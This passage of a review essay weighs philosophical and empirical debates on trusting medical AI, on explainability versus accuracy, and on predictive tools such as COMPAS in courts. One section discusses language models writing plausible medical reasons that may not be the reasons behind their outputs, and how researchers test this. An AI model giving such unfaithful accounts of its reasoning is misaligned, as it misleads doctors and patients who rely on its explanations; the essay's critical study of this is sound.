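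Ryan's practical worry is that if people call a driverless car trustworthy, they may come to treat the car as the responsible party and excuse its manufacturer. Some philosophers have argued that it would be unfair to blame the makers of a machine that learns, because nobody fully controls what it does. Ryan answers that a company should still be held responsible when its product behaves in a way it did not plan, and that it would be good if liability made companies more cautious. This is a good argument for holding companies liable, but it does not show that talk of trust would stop anyone from doing so. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, suggests that blame is hard to assign simply because so many people design, install and maintain each system.

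Some philosophers argue that even if engineers could one day build a machine with moral motives, its users would need its reliability rather than those motives. A doctor looking at a flag from EchoNext wants to know whether the flag is right, and learning that the system meant well would not help her much. A second number showing how reliable the system is on similar cases would help her more, because she could then depend on it more where it is usually right and less where it is often wrong.

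That is persuasive as long as the second figure is accurate. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a doctor cannot tell from a high confidence score that the system is operating in conditions where no one has validated it, which is what she most needs to know. Somebody also has to calculate the figure honestly and correct it when it drifts, so the doctor seems to need to trust that person even if she doesn't need to trust the machine.

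*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the companies behind medical AI, which, unlike software, can betray people. It objects to governments and firms trying to "build trust" in AI before the public has good reasons to trust it. It describes care.data, a 2013 English scheme to reuse patients' general practice records for research and other purposes. People worried about their privacy and about what commercial partners would do with the records, and the scheme was withdrawn. Officials often cite it as a lesson in how damaging it is to lose public trust. The paper concludes instead that the people in charge did not take the objections seriously.

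A voluntary code of ethics does little to solve this problem, because it reassures only those who already expect the company to follow it. Kerasidou and colleagues want enforceable laws, contracts and penalties, so that companies have a selfish reason to behave well. Legal scholars they cite found that English law tended to protect the technology companies and leave clinicians responsible for defects in the systems they chose to use. In effect, Kerasidou and colleagues would at first accept companies that behave like Potter's employer, whose fear of the law protects his staff whether or not he ever comes to respect them. Trust might grow later, once companies have earned it.

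*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* discusses a similar proposal by Graham, who would replace trust with "confidence", meaning reliance with a guarantee attached. For AI, this would mean that developers faced sanctions if, for example, they failed to be open about their systems in terms people could understand and check. Under both proposals, a company with a very accurate product would still have to show who will answer for the product's mistakes.

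### Defences of trust in AI

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley with a definition of trust that machines can satisfy. As Zanotti and colleagues report it, a physician trusts a medical AI if she is willing to rely on it without deliberately seeking further information about how well it can do the job. At first she relies on it but checks the results. After enough cases she has a fair idea of how well it performs and what kinds of error it makes. She trusts it once she stops revising those beliefs and just uses it.

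Ferrario and colleagues call this simple trust, and it may involve little thought. It becomes reflective trust when the physician also believes that the trust is justified. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (Starke and Ienca, 2022) describes a third kind in the same scheme, paradigmatic trust, in which she no longer assesses the system, but only because her earlier assessments supported trusting it. None of these kinds of trust requires the machine to have motives. Accuracy provides nearly all the justification for the trust, since the beliefs that the physician stops revising are about performance.

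Stan is a problem for this definition. After enough Mondays he might stop watching Jane's house and assume she will be out. By this definition he would then trust her, but Hatherley told the story because it seems wrong to say so. Ferrario and colleagues could accept this result, or say that their definition is meant only for trust in machines. Nickel objects on practical grounds that if trusting a system only means that the doctor has stopped checking it, she "has only herself to blame" when it fails, and has no claim against the people who encouraged her to depend on it. Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an alternative to both the rational accounts and those based on motives, which he finds difficult to apply to AI.

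Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, doubts that the question matters. Mainz argues that if trust requires motives, medical AI obviously cannot be trustworthy, but criticising it for this makes no more sense than criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Mainz holds that people mostly care about accurate outputs and consistent performance, and adds in a note that bias matters too. If an algorithm consistently does better than practitioners, all things considered, they ought to follow its recommendations.

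This is a good answer to anyone who rejects an AI system merely because it has no goodwill, but a weaker one to Hatherley, who is worried about the doctor's place in the patient's care. Patients might mind the system's lack of goodwill if it replaced a doctor who had it. Even a hospital that cared only about health outcomes would have to take this seriously if patients who trust their doctors are more likely to describe their symptoms frankly and take their medicine.

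Mainz also objects that Hatherley considers only accounts of trust between people. Mark Coeckelbergh has defended an account of trust between agents in general, in which calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. But this makes trustworthiness depend on what people believe. A useless diagnostic system would count as trustworthy as long as marketing convinced its users that it worked, and Ryan calls this kind of trust misplaced.

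The other objection is that trusting somebody does not in itself create an obligation. Mainz imagines a doctor, Jones, and his patient, Smith, who are both Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only if he has a blood transfusion from his daughter. He refuses, and trusts Jones not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion was possible. Jones welcomes this trust and says nothing, and Smith dies. Hatherley's view implies that Jones had a moral obligation to keep quiet, which Mainz finds implausible.

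Readers may not share that intuition, given how seriously doctors take confidentiality. Hatherley could also say that trust creates an obligation that stronger ones can override, much as Ryan allows that you may report a friend who has kidnapped a politician and trusts you not to tell. Even if Mainz is right that a doctor's duties come from her role or from the facts of the case, an AI system cannot bear those duties either, so Hatherley's contrast between doctors and machines would still hold.

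Other defenders of trust in medical AI agree that trust takes more than accuracy, and they try to identify the extra element without attributing feelings to machines. *Intentional machines* (Starke et al., 2022) defends trust in AI against the charges that such trust is confused and that it is dangerous. As Starke and Ienca summarise it, the paper's model has three dimensions: whether the system works under the specified conditions (reliability), how well it performs its task (competence), and whether the "intentions" its developers built into it are compatible with its user's.

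The third dimension can matter a great deal. Developers might build a system to save an insurer money by predicting which patients will be expensive to treat. A doctor who wants to find the sickest patients would have a reason not to trust it, even if its predictions were very accurate. Hatherley would probably say that the intentions belong to the developers, so the doctor should distrust them rather than the system.

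Starke and Ienca also ask whether people trust a system for the right reasons. A patient might follow a good doctor's advice only because the doctor is a distant friend of his sister-in-law, and a user might trust a good AI system only because it is convenient. Both may do well, but the same reasons could lead them to trust a charlatan or a bad system next time. On this view, justified trust requires both an accurate system and some evidence of its accuracy, even if that evidence is only a regulator's approval based on suitable trials. This is stricter than Goldman's theory of justified belief, which does not require such evidence. Starke and Ienca are just as concerned about unjustified distrust, which can deprive patients of an accurate diagnosis.

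Nickel's account is the most developed of these defences. For example, a doctor who used to decide for herself which frail patients should have a certain intervention may now mostly follow a colour-coded risk score that software calculates from their records. Nickel would say she has given the system discretionary authority, the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance. She trusts the system if she does this because she predicts that it will perform well and also thinks that it ought to, given its purpose. If she follows the score only because she has no other good option, she does not trust the system.

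According to Nickel, an AI system that ought to do something is "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". The obligation falls on the people who develop the system and put it into use. By inviting the doctor to hand over some of her authority, they take on a duty to her to make sure the system works as it should. She will probably never meet them, but Nickel thinks that people often trust strangers in this way. For example, someone quarantined at home can come to trust whoever delivers parcels to the building without knowing whether it is one person or several.

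If this is right, trusting an AI system does not have to cause the shift of blame onto the system that Ryan fears. Such trust could give the doctor a clearer complaint against the developers. Nickel also concedes a good deal to Ryan, who never denied that people can trust companies, and the two are close on who owes what to whom. In one of Ryan's examples, eBay's customers rely on the website and trust the company, or the people in it, to treat them fairly. Nickel would say that they trust the company through the website.

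They differ more over what the doctor may do with an output. Nickel thinks she can reasonably let the system settle a question, and he gives four tests for whether she should:

1. Which question is she handing over?
2. Are there good reasons for doing so?
3. Does she have access to those reasons?
4. Is the authority properly limited?

A clinician's main reason for handing over a question is that the system makes fewer mistakes than she does, but there can be practical reasons too, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions across a ward. Accuracy bears mainly on the second test. A system that accurately predicts which patients will return to hospital could still fail the third if managers were secretly using it to compare doctors. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, the report of an international panel, similarly defines trust in medical AI as giving a system discretionary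 power over a specific task, and recommends promoting such trust only where it is warranted.

### Trusting people and relying on outputs

Hanhart and Zohar, writing in October 2026, adopt Ferrario and colleagues' definition of trust but draw a very different lesson from it. If trusting an output means no longer checking it, they argue, then a course that teaches doctors "calibrated trust" in AI encourages the wrong attitude. In their view, doctors should only rely on an output, and should ask each time whether they have good grounds to do so. Trust belongs to the people and institutions that have made commitments and can answer for breaking them, including the developer who chose the training data, the regulator who licensed the system, the hospital that bought it and those who monitor how it performs there.

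Hanhart and Zohar give the example of IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In 2018 American regulators authorised it to do this without a physician's review. In their example, a trainee eye doctor is looking at the retina of a 58-year-old who has had diabetes for 15 years and whom the system has cleared. The trainee has good reason to trust the people behind the system, because the regulator approved it, the hospital chose it, and the published trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. But the patient's photograph is near the lower limit of the quality on which the developers validated the system, and the trial deliberately included extra people likely to have the disease. Hanhart and Zohar think doctors move too easily from trusting the institutions to relying on a particular result.

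A poor photograph is a reason for caution, but if the disease is rarer in the clinic than it was in the trial, a negative result is more likely to be correct in the clinic, other things being equal. So the trainee can learn something about her patient from the trial figures if she knows how to adjust them. Hanhart and Zohar deny that such figures can ever be enough to justify relying on the result. Whether they are right depends on what anyone can infer about a single case from an average, which is a separate question from where trust belongs.

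Their division reserves trust for cases where betrayal and blame make sense, which should satisfy Hatherley and Ryan, and it explains why doctors feel entitled to expect something of these systems. But it is hard to see how a doctor can avoid trusting an output she cannot check. IDx-DR gives her a verdict and a photograph without showing how it got from one to the other, and in primary care she may not be able to read the photograph herself. If she uses the system, she seems to be trusting it in the sense that Hanhart and Zohar warn against.

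A doctor who cannot check an AI system's result can still check whether the conditions for relying on it are met. Hanhart and Zohar want doctors to be able to say what kinds of patients a system was tested on, whether the current patient fits, and when they would refuse to rely on it. They place the rest of the responsibility on hospitals. Before buying a system, a hospital should ask what a doctor can do if she doubts a result, and it should give her the time to do it.

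### Whether the disagreement is only about words

The positions give accuracy very different amounts of weight:

| Position | Can people trust an AI system? | What accuracy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hatherley; Ryan | No, they can only rely on it | None of its trustworthiness, but much of its reliability |
| Kerasidou and colleagues | They should aim for reliance first, backed by law | Part of what reliance requires |
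| Ferrario and colleagues | Yes, by relying on it with little checking | Nearly all of what justifies trust |
| Mainz | Perhaps, but it matters little | Most of what matters |
| Starke and colleagues | Yes | Part of trustworthiness; the developers' purposes also count |
| Nickel | Yes, by letting it settle a question | Part: the main reason to give it authority |
| Hanhart and Zohar | They can trust the people behind it and rely on its outputs | Part of the grounds for trusting those people; never enough alone to rely on an output |

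Some of this disagreement is verbal. Zanotti and colleagues note that philosophers agree neither on what "trust" means nor on which relationships are examples of it, so they have no neutral set of cases on which to test their definitions. Ordinary speech is little help, since people say that they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist. The writers in this debate mostly agree about the facts: today's AI systems have no goodwill, some of them are very accurate, and human beings are responsible for them. Someone who knew all this and still wondered whether the systems were "really" trustworthy might have no further facts to learn.

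But people who choose different definitions can give doctors different advice. Suppose later tests have confirmed a system's results in 500 cases, and the hospital then replaces its scanner. A doctor who trusts the system, in Ferrario and colleagues' sense, has stopped monitoring its performance and may not notice if it gets worse. Hanhart and Zohar would have her keep asking whether the conditions still hold. She could hardly investigate every output from every system she uses, so it makes sense for the hospital to do most of the monitoring and warn her when something changes. She would then be trusting the hospital and would have reason to blame it if nobody was monitoring the system.

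The definition of trust also affects who can complain. If a developer issues an update that makes a system miss more tumours, and tells nobody, everyone in the debate would blame the developer for the harm to patients. Nickel can add that the developer has wronged the doctor, who gave the system authority at the developer's invitation. If trust is only reliance without checking, the doctor's complaint needs another basis, such as the contract. Kerasidou and colleagues would ask whether a court would enforce it.

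The policy dispute is about the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group published in 2019. The group wanted everything involved in an AI system's life cycle to be trustworthy, including the technology itself. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Hatherley and Ryan both prefer the term "reliable AI", and Ryan thinks we should try to make organisations trustworthy rather than AI.

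Zanotti and colleagues defend the guidelines' use of the word "trustworthy." The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Accuracy is only one part of technical robustness and safety. Zanotti and colleagues argue that if policymakers asked only for reliable AI, they would lose the word that covers everything else. They therefore propose a notion of trust specific to AI, separate from trust between people. Like ordinary trust, it would require reliability and something more, and the person who trusts would be taking a risk. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, likewise rejects both dismissing trust in artificial agents completely and trying to apply "genuine" trust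 to them.

Zanotti and colleagues use the example of algorithms that detect skin cancer, some of which perform much worse on darker skin. The example is not ideal for their purpose because this unfairness is also a failure of accuracy, which developers would find if they tested the system separately on patients with different skin tones. Oversight and accountability are better examples, since no measure of accuracy includes whether a person can overrule the system or who will compensate a patient whom it harms.

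Ryan could accept all seven requirements and address them to companies. The name would then matter much less than whether the requirements survived the change and were enforced. The label "reliable AI" might lead regulators to look only at performance, and "trustworthy AI" might let a company advertise a moral quality that its software cannot have. The guidelines were voluntary, though they helped inspire the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. They also include a principle of explicability, under which people should be able to explain a system's decisions, as far as possible, to those affected. An opaque system could fail to meet this principle even if it were highly accurate and its makers were fully accountable.

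## The case for requiring explanations as well

Holm's Explanation View is stricter than the European guidelines' principle of explicability. It allows a clinician to use an opaque system's output only if she is offered a post hoc explanation of why the system produced it. A separate method generates this explanation, such as a heat map over a scan, after the system produces its output. People who hold this view can accept the system's test results, but they think a doctor needs more than excellent evidence that an output is correct before she acts on it.

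People who favor requiring explanations disagree about who needs them. Some argue that doctors owe patients an explanation, and others that doctors make better decisions when they have one themselves.

### Reasons owed to patients

The best-known example comes from Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They imagine a network trained on the records of millions of patients that is far more accurate than any human expert on an aggressive, poorly understood breast cancer. For a patient called Mary, it ranks surgical removal of both breasts well above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Her doctor can tell her the rankings, the side effects and how accurate the system has been. But if Mary would much prefer the hormone treatment and asks why it is so unlikely to work for her, her doctor cannot tell her, because nobody knows.

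Bjerring and Busch think the doctor faces a conflict. She ought to follow a source she knows is better than she is, but she also ought to deliberate with Mary using shared information, and she has little to share. They do not say which obligation should give way. Validation gives the doctor good reason to think the system is right, but Holm argues that it does not entitle her to defer to the system here, because Mary also needs to know why it favours surgery. Doctors who practise evidence-based medicine are supposed to combine the best available evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values, and for many decisions that means working through the options with the patient.

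Holm adds that a model's output is never enough to decide on a treatment, because the right treatment depends partly on the patient's values, as it did for the chemotherapy doses. But Mary's doctor would need to ask about her values even if the model were completely transparent, so this point doesn't support requiring explanations.

It is also unclear how much an explanation would help Mary. She might want to know which facts in her record pushed hormone treatment down the list, or why her cancer would respond badly to hormones. Explanation methods answer at most the first question. If the answer was her age, two blood results and the distance she lives from the hospital, she would understand her cancer little better than before. She might learn more from her chances of survival under each treatment and the number of similar women in the data, which good validation could supply. But if hormone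 treatment ranked low because her record wrongly listed it as something she had already tried, an explanation could help her find and correct the mistake.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors need reasons to care for patients properly, as well as to help them choose. A patient may refuse to believe bad news, and a doctor who can explain how she reached the diagnosis is more likely to persuade him to accept treatment. Patients are also more likely to persevere through a drug's side effects if they know why they are taking it. Chan cites evidence that patients keep to their treatment better when doctors answer all their questions, and quotes a transplant survivor who felt that doctors were hiding things when they gave too little information. However, this evidence is about doctors answering patients' questions, most of which are not about how an algorithm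 works.

Chan would allow opaque systems when a patient is so ill that there is little to lose, and when a doctor uses the system as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker. In the second case, the system suggests something the doctor had missed, and she should act on it only if she can confirm it from her own experience, published studies or other facts about the patient.

How much this rule excludes depends on the output. EchoNext's flag on Louie Quiros would pass, provided a scan counts as confirmation. REDMOD's flags are harder to confirm because the CT scans look normal to radiologists. A primary care doctor may have nothing to check an all-clear from IDx-DR against. So the rule excludes many cases in which a system can detect what doctors cannot, which is where its accuracy is most valuable.

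Bjerring and Busch answer the obvious objection to these arguments, that doctors already use tests and drugs they cannot explain. When a family doctor does not understand a new blood test, they say, some specialist does. Even if nobody understands how a drug works, the doctor still knows what sort of people took part in the trials and how they fared. An opaque network, by contrast, might base its estimate on a mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

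In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) respond that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people whose data the developers used. That seems a sound reason to believe the output. But a drug trial leaves the doctor to decide whether the drug suits her patient, whereas Mary's network has already compared the treatments for her, and she wants to discuss that comparison. The precedent of unexplained tests therefore gives more support to systems that supply a finding than to systems that recommend what to do.

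Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They find the case against opaque systems that make decisions autonomously compelling, but conclude that nobody has shown explanations to be necessary where a clinician decides. They think many critics confuse the two. They also point out how often medicine does without explanations. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom for which they never receive a biomedical explanation, and about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. (They reject the popular comparison with MRI scanners, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics.)

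These examples show that patients can consent without knowing the cause of their illness, but not quite that they can consent without being given reasons. A doctor who cannot explain a symptom can usually say which diseases she has ruled out and how, and experts who write a guideline can explain their recommendations.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue that if a doctor has other knowledge with which to judge an AI system's treatment recommendation, she can explain her decision to the patient without the system's reasons. Without such knowledge, they say, she could not assess those reasons and would have to rely on the system's record. But this overlooks doctors who could judge the recommendation if they knew what to look up.

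### What doctors can do with reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment when a transparent AI model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and changes her mind after learning that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked.

If the model had been opaque, she would have had to choose between a treatment that was probably worse and one that went against her own judgement for no reason she could see. Lim and colleagues think that deferring in this way could compromise her integrity. Her patient might not mind, and they accept that deferring would have led to the same treatment. Explanations can benefit patients in other cases. A doctor who can see the model's reasons may notice when it wrongly gives weight to ethnicity, and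 may learn something that helps her next patient. Researchers have also learned from a model that predicted how patients would fare when a machine took over the work of their heart and lungs after a cardiac arrest. The model gave weight to creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys, and researchers then included creatinine in a new score for choosing whom to treat.

Lim and colleagues make a weaker claim than Holm. They think transparency is one reason to prefer a system, but hospitals should weigh it against accuracy and speed, and it may count for little in an emergency. They discuss a patient called Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active life, and that his doctor could use the explanation to start a conversation about what matters to him. This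 overrates the explanation, because the doctor should have that conversation anyway and would only be guessing why badminton affected the recommendation.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue for interpretable systems on the basis of results for patients. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be lethal too. A system helps patients only if doctors use it well, and people are more inclined to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque. In the earlier example, an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a more intelligible one finds 90. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct flags and 90% of the other's, they will follow up 76 cancers with the opaque model and 81 with the intelligible one.

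Explanations could also make outcomes worse, since a plausible one might persuade doctors to accept more of a model's mistakes. Only experiments on doctors can show which effect is larger. Hatherley and colleagues' argument doesn't contradict London, who objected to giving up accuracy without some benefit to make up for it. The possible benefit they identify, doctors' greater willingness to follow an interpretable model, would disappear if training or experience made doctors just as willing to follow the opaque one.

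### When interpretability costs accuracy

Hospitals would not face this choice if interpretable models were just as accurate, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they often are. She wants developers to build models that people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such a model might be a scorecard or decision tree small enough to fit on an index card, or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor. In a model of reoffending, for example, the contribution from age could fall as people get older and then level off.

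Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simplicity often costs nothing. The Rashomon effect is the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models may fit the same data about equally well. Rudin's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In many problems the outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes.
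2. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to less complex ones.
3. Among these, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

Rudin learned that interpretability can increase accuracy from predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using data that included records of cables from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple model. Because the power company's engineers could understand the simple model, they pointed out problems in the data, and the predictions improved.

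The argument depends on noise and on simple functions being able to approximate complex ones. Rudin accepts that it does not apply in the same way to problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer is not a matter of chance. She also accepts that complex networks dominate work on images and language. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier survey she wrote with colleagues, made the stronger claim that interpretable models could match opaque ones even on the hardest image tests.

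Medical scans and ECGs do not fit neatly into either category. A scan may leave it uncertain whether a person has a disease, as Rudin's argument requires. But the evidence may be spread over thousands of pixels or voltage readings, and a formula short enough for an index card is unlikely to approximate a network that uses them all.

Recent results on tabular data (data that fits in a spreadsheet, such as ages and blood results) give Rudin considerable support, with exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable, which matched all the standard opaque models on two datasets and did slightly worse than two of them on a third. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), a hospital study of patients' risk of falling, the opaque model scored higher than the interpretable one, but both were much better than the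 tool already in use.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies one reason for such gaps. Additive models compete well with neural networks on tabular data, especially when data is scarce, but they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several factors acting together. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys, and a model that adds up the separate effects of age, kidney function and the drug would miss this.

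A hospital can't easily tell in advance which kind of problem it has. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to sort cases into categories, such as sick and healthy, no method was consistently best, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity were little help in choosing one. A developer will probably have to build both an interpretable model and an uninterpretable one to find out how much accuracy, if any, the interpretable one loses.

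There is less evidence about images. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) discusses a model that assesses lumps on mammograms by comparing parts of the image with typical examples it has learned. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how a network without this constraint would have performed, so the result does not show how much accuracy, if any, the developers gave up.

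Blackman and Veerapen think mathematics settles whether requiring explainable models sacrifices accuracy. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set. This is correct, but the two could be equally accurate. Developers also have limited data and rarely find the best possible model. A restriction can help them if it rules out models that would do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. Grote would accept somewhat lower accuracy in return for a model whose workings people understand and whose performance is stable across settings. Researchers have to test whether interpretable models are in fact more stable.

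Rudin's position is closer to London's than it first appears. As Hatherley and colleagues report it, she would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model can match its accuracy, and London's argument does not count against an interpretable model that can. Rudin and London differ mainly over how often such a model exists and how hard developers should have to look for it. If the opaque model is more accurate, as it may well be for scans, the Explanation View has to depend on post hoc explanations.

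### Whether post hoc explanations give the real reasons

Suppose a system reports pneumonia, and its heat map highlights the lower left lung. The doctor knows where the system found its evidence but not what the evidence was. It might have been the shape of a shadow, its brightness or a flaw in the image. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. People tend to assume that the system used whatever they themselves find significant, so a doctor may take the map as confirmation of her own opinion.

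Holm suggests adding text that states which features mattered, which would help if the text were true. But Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, object that post hoc methods produce rationales "which are not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions". Rudin goes further, saying that such explanations must be wrong because they misrepresent how the model reached its output.

Holm replies that a simplified explanation of a neural network could still be genuine. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gases as simpler than they are, yet it can explain why a sealed container may burst when heated. This is a good answer to Rudin's claim that the explanations must be wrong, but a weaker one to Babic's objection. Physicists have tested the gas law and know roughly when it fails, and Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet that standard.

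Some popular explanation methods have done badly in tests. Grote describes an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues made heat maps for a trained network and for an untrained one with random settings. They also compared a normal network with one trained on randomly shuffled labels. If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should look very different when the network has learned nothing useful, but often the maps barely changed. Another team found similar problems with medical images. A doctor could therefore be reassured by a heat map that would have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing about medicine.

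In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on models that make predictions from patients' records over time. They judged several methods too unreliable, and two well-known ones, LIME and KernelSHAP, too computationally demanding to be practical. But attention, which uses the weights that some networks give to different parts of their input, explained predictions faithfully and efficiently when used properly.

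A doctor may be able to get a broadly true explanation of some systems. But, as Durán and Jongsma objected, she would also need a reason to believe the explanation, so the Explanation View adds to what she must trust on the basis of validation.

Explanations may be more useful to the people who check a system before doctors use it. Researchers examined networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays and found that many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote thinks heat maps can help expose such glaring faults. Supporters of the Validation View can welcome this, since finding a fault before deployment does not require an explanation for every patient.

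### Written reasons from language models

Language models can produce text that looks much more like a doctor's explanation. If Mary asked one why it had ranked surgery above hormone treatment, it could give her several paragraphs of clear medical reasoning and answer her follow-up questions. This would satisfy the Explanation View only if her doctor could learn from this reasoning why the model produced that ranking.

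The reasons a language model gives for a ranking might justify the ranking without explaining how the model reached it. Lim and colleagues give the example of someone who reports a coworker for stealing office supplies. The theft justifies the report, but he actually made it because he dislikes the coworker and wants him to suffer. Similarly, a language model could give good medical reasons for a recommendation it had reached in some other way.

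This is especially likely when one model writes the reasons for another's output. Suppose EchoNext flagged an ECG and a chatbot added a paragraph about what was suspicious in it. Unless the chatbot had information about how EchoNext had processed that recording, it could only describe what might make an ECG suspicious in general. Lim and colleagues compare such a model to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. They cite logical errors by GPT-4. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but the objection gets stronger as models improve, because flaws in a more skilful defence are harder to spot.

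They admit that a model would be valuable if it reasoned well and pointed out when the other system seemed wrong. But they ask why the hospital would not use that model to make the predictions if it was also highly accurate.

If the same model makes the recommendation and gives the reasons, those reasons are more likely to be the ones that led to the recommendation, particularly if the model writes them before it reaches an answer. It could still leave out something that affected the answer or include something that did not. Researchers can test for this by changing details of the case. Suppose the model lists Mary's liver tests as its reason for ranking hormone treatment low. Researchers can replace the results with normal ones and run the model again. If the ranking stays the same, the liver tests were not decisive, although they may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If the ranking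 changes when they alter only her postcode, which the model left out of its explanation, then its stated reasons were incomplete. A high score for diagnosis cannot replace this test, because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them.

Stated reasons can be useful even if they fail the test. If the model cites a clinical trial, Mary's doctor can read it, check that the participants resembled Mary, and discuss the results with her. Lim and colleagues agree that such justifications can help doctors think critically, and Chan's co-pilot rule would permit them. Mary would then have the discussion Holm wants her to have, even though nobody would know why the model recommended surgery. This suggests that shared decision-making requires good reasons for the treatment, but not necessarily the system's own reasons. If so, Holm's argument supports a weaker requirement than the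 Explanation View.

But even the weaker requirement is hard to meet when the model has found a pattern that nobody has studied, because there may be no trial for the doctor to read. She would have only the model's record of accuracy and a well-written explanation that might have nothing to do with the pattern.

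## What accuracy leaves out when courts and agencies judge people

Unlike Mary, who can refuse surgery however highly the model ranks it, Eric Loomis could not refuse his sentence. Wisconsin prosecutors charged him with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. All of his scores were high. The judge told him that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

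When a court or agency judges someone, an accurate prediction may harm the decision subject (the person the decision is about). A patient usually agrees to be tested and wants the same thing as her doctor, and she is better off if the test correctly finds a tumour. But a court could use Loomis's score against him without his agreement, and a correct high score would harm him as much as an incorrect one. Parents whom a county investigates for child maltreatment are in much the same position, as are people whose benefits an agency stops.

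Courts also owe people a hearing. In 1977 a plurality of the US Supreme Court concluded that Florida had denied a man due process by sentencing him to death partly on information "which he had no opportunity to deny or explain". That objection would apply even if the information were true. Detaining someone also removes much of the evidence needed to check the court's forecast, because nobody will find out what he would have done if released.

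### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that accuracy alone can't justify *predictive optimization*, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it uses a model to admit the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count. Neither does training a model to copy admissions officers, because that model predicts the officers' judgments rather than what happens to the students.

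Officials have good reasons to find this attractive. Someone who writes eligibility rules by hand has to defend them, and interest groups will lobby for exceptions. A model seems to find the best rule in the data. Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight with serious consequences. Wang and colleagues list what each system's users want to know and what the system predicts instead:

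| System | What users want to know | What it predicts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or how much bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement, or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whom to interview or hire |
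| Navigate | Dropping out of education | Varies, for example graduation within four years | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether reviewers judged someone to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whom to put in a programme for high-risk patients |
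| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death, or the policy lapsing | Whether to insure someone, and at what price |

COMPAS has much the same problem as Wu and Zhang's face classifier, because its data show whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime. Even if it predicted every re-arrest correctly, it would overstate crime in neighbourhoods that the police watch more closely.

Wang and colleagues describe six other shortcomings:

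- **Good predictions can lead to bad decisions.** A court may set high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, and the high bail may itself make him more likely to.
- **The data often come from somewhere else.** The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
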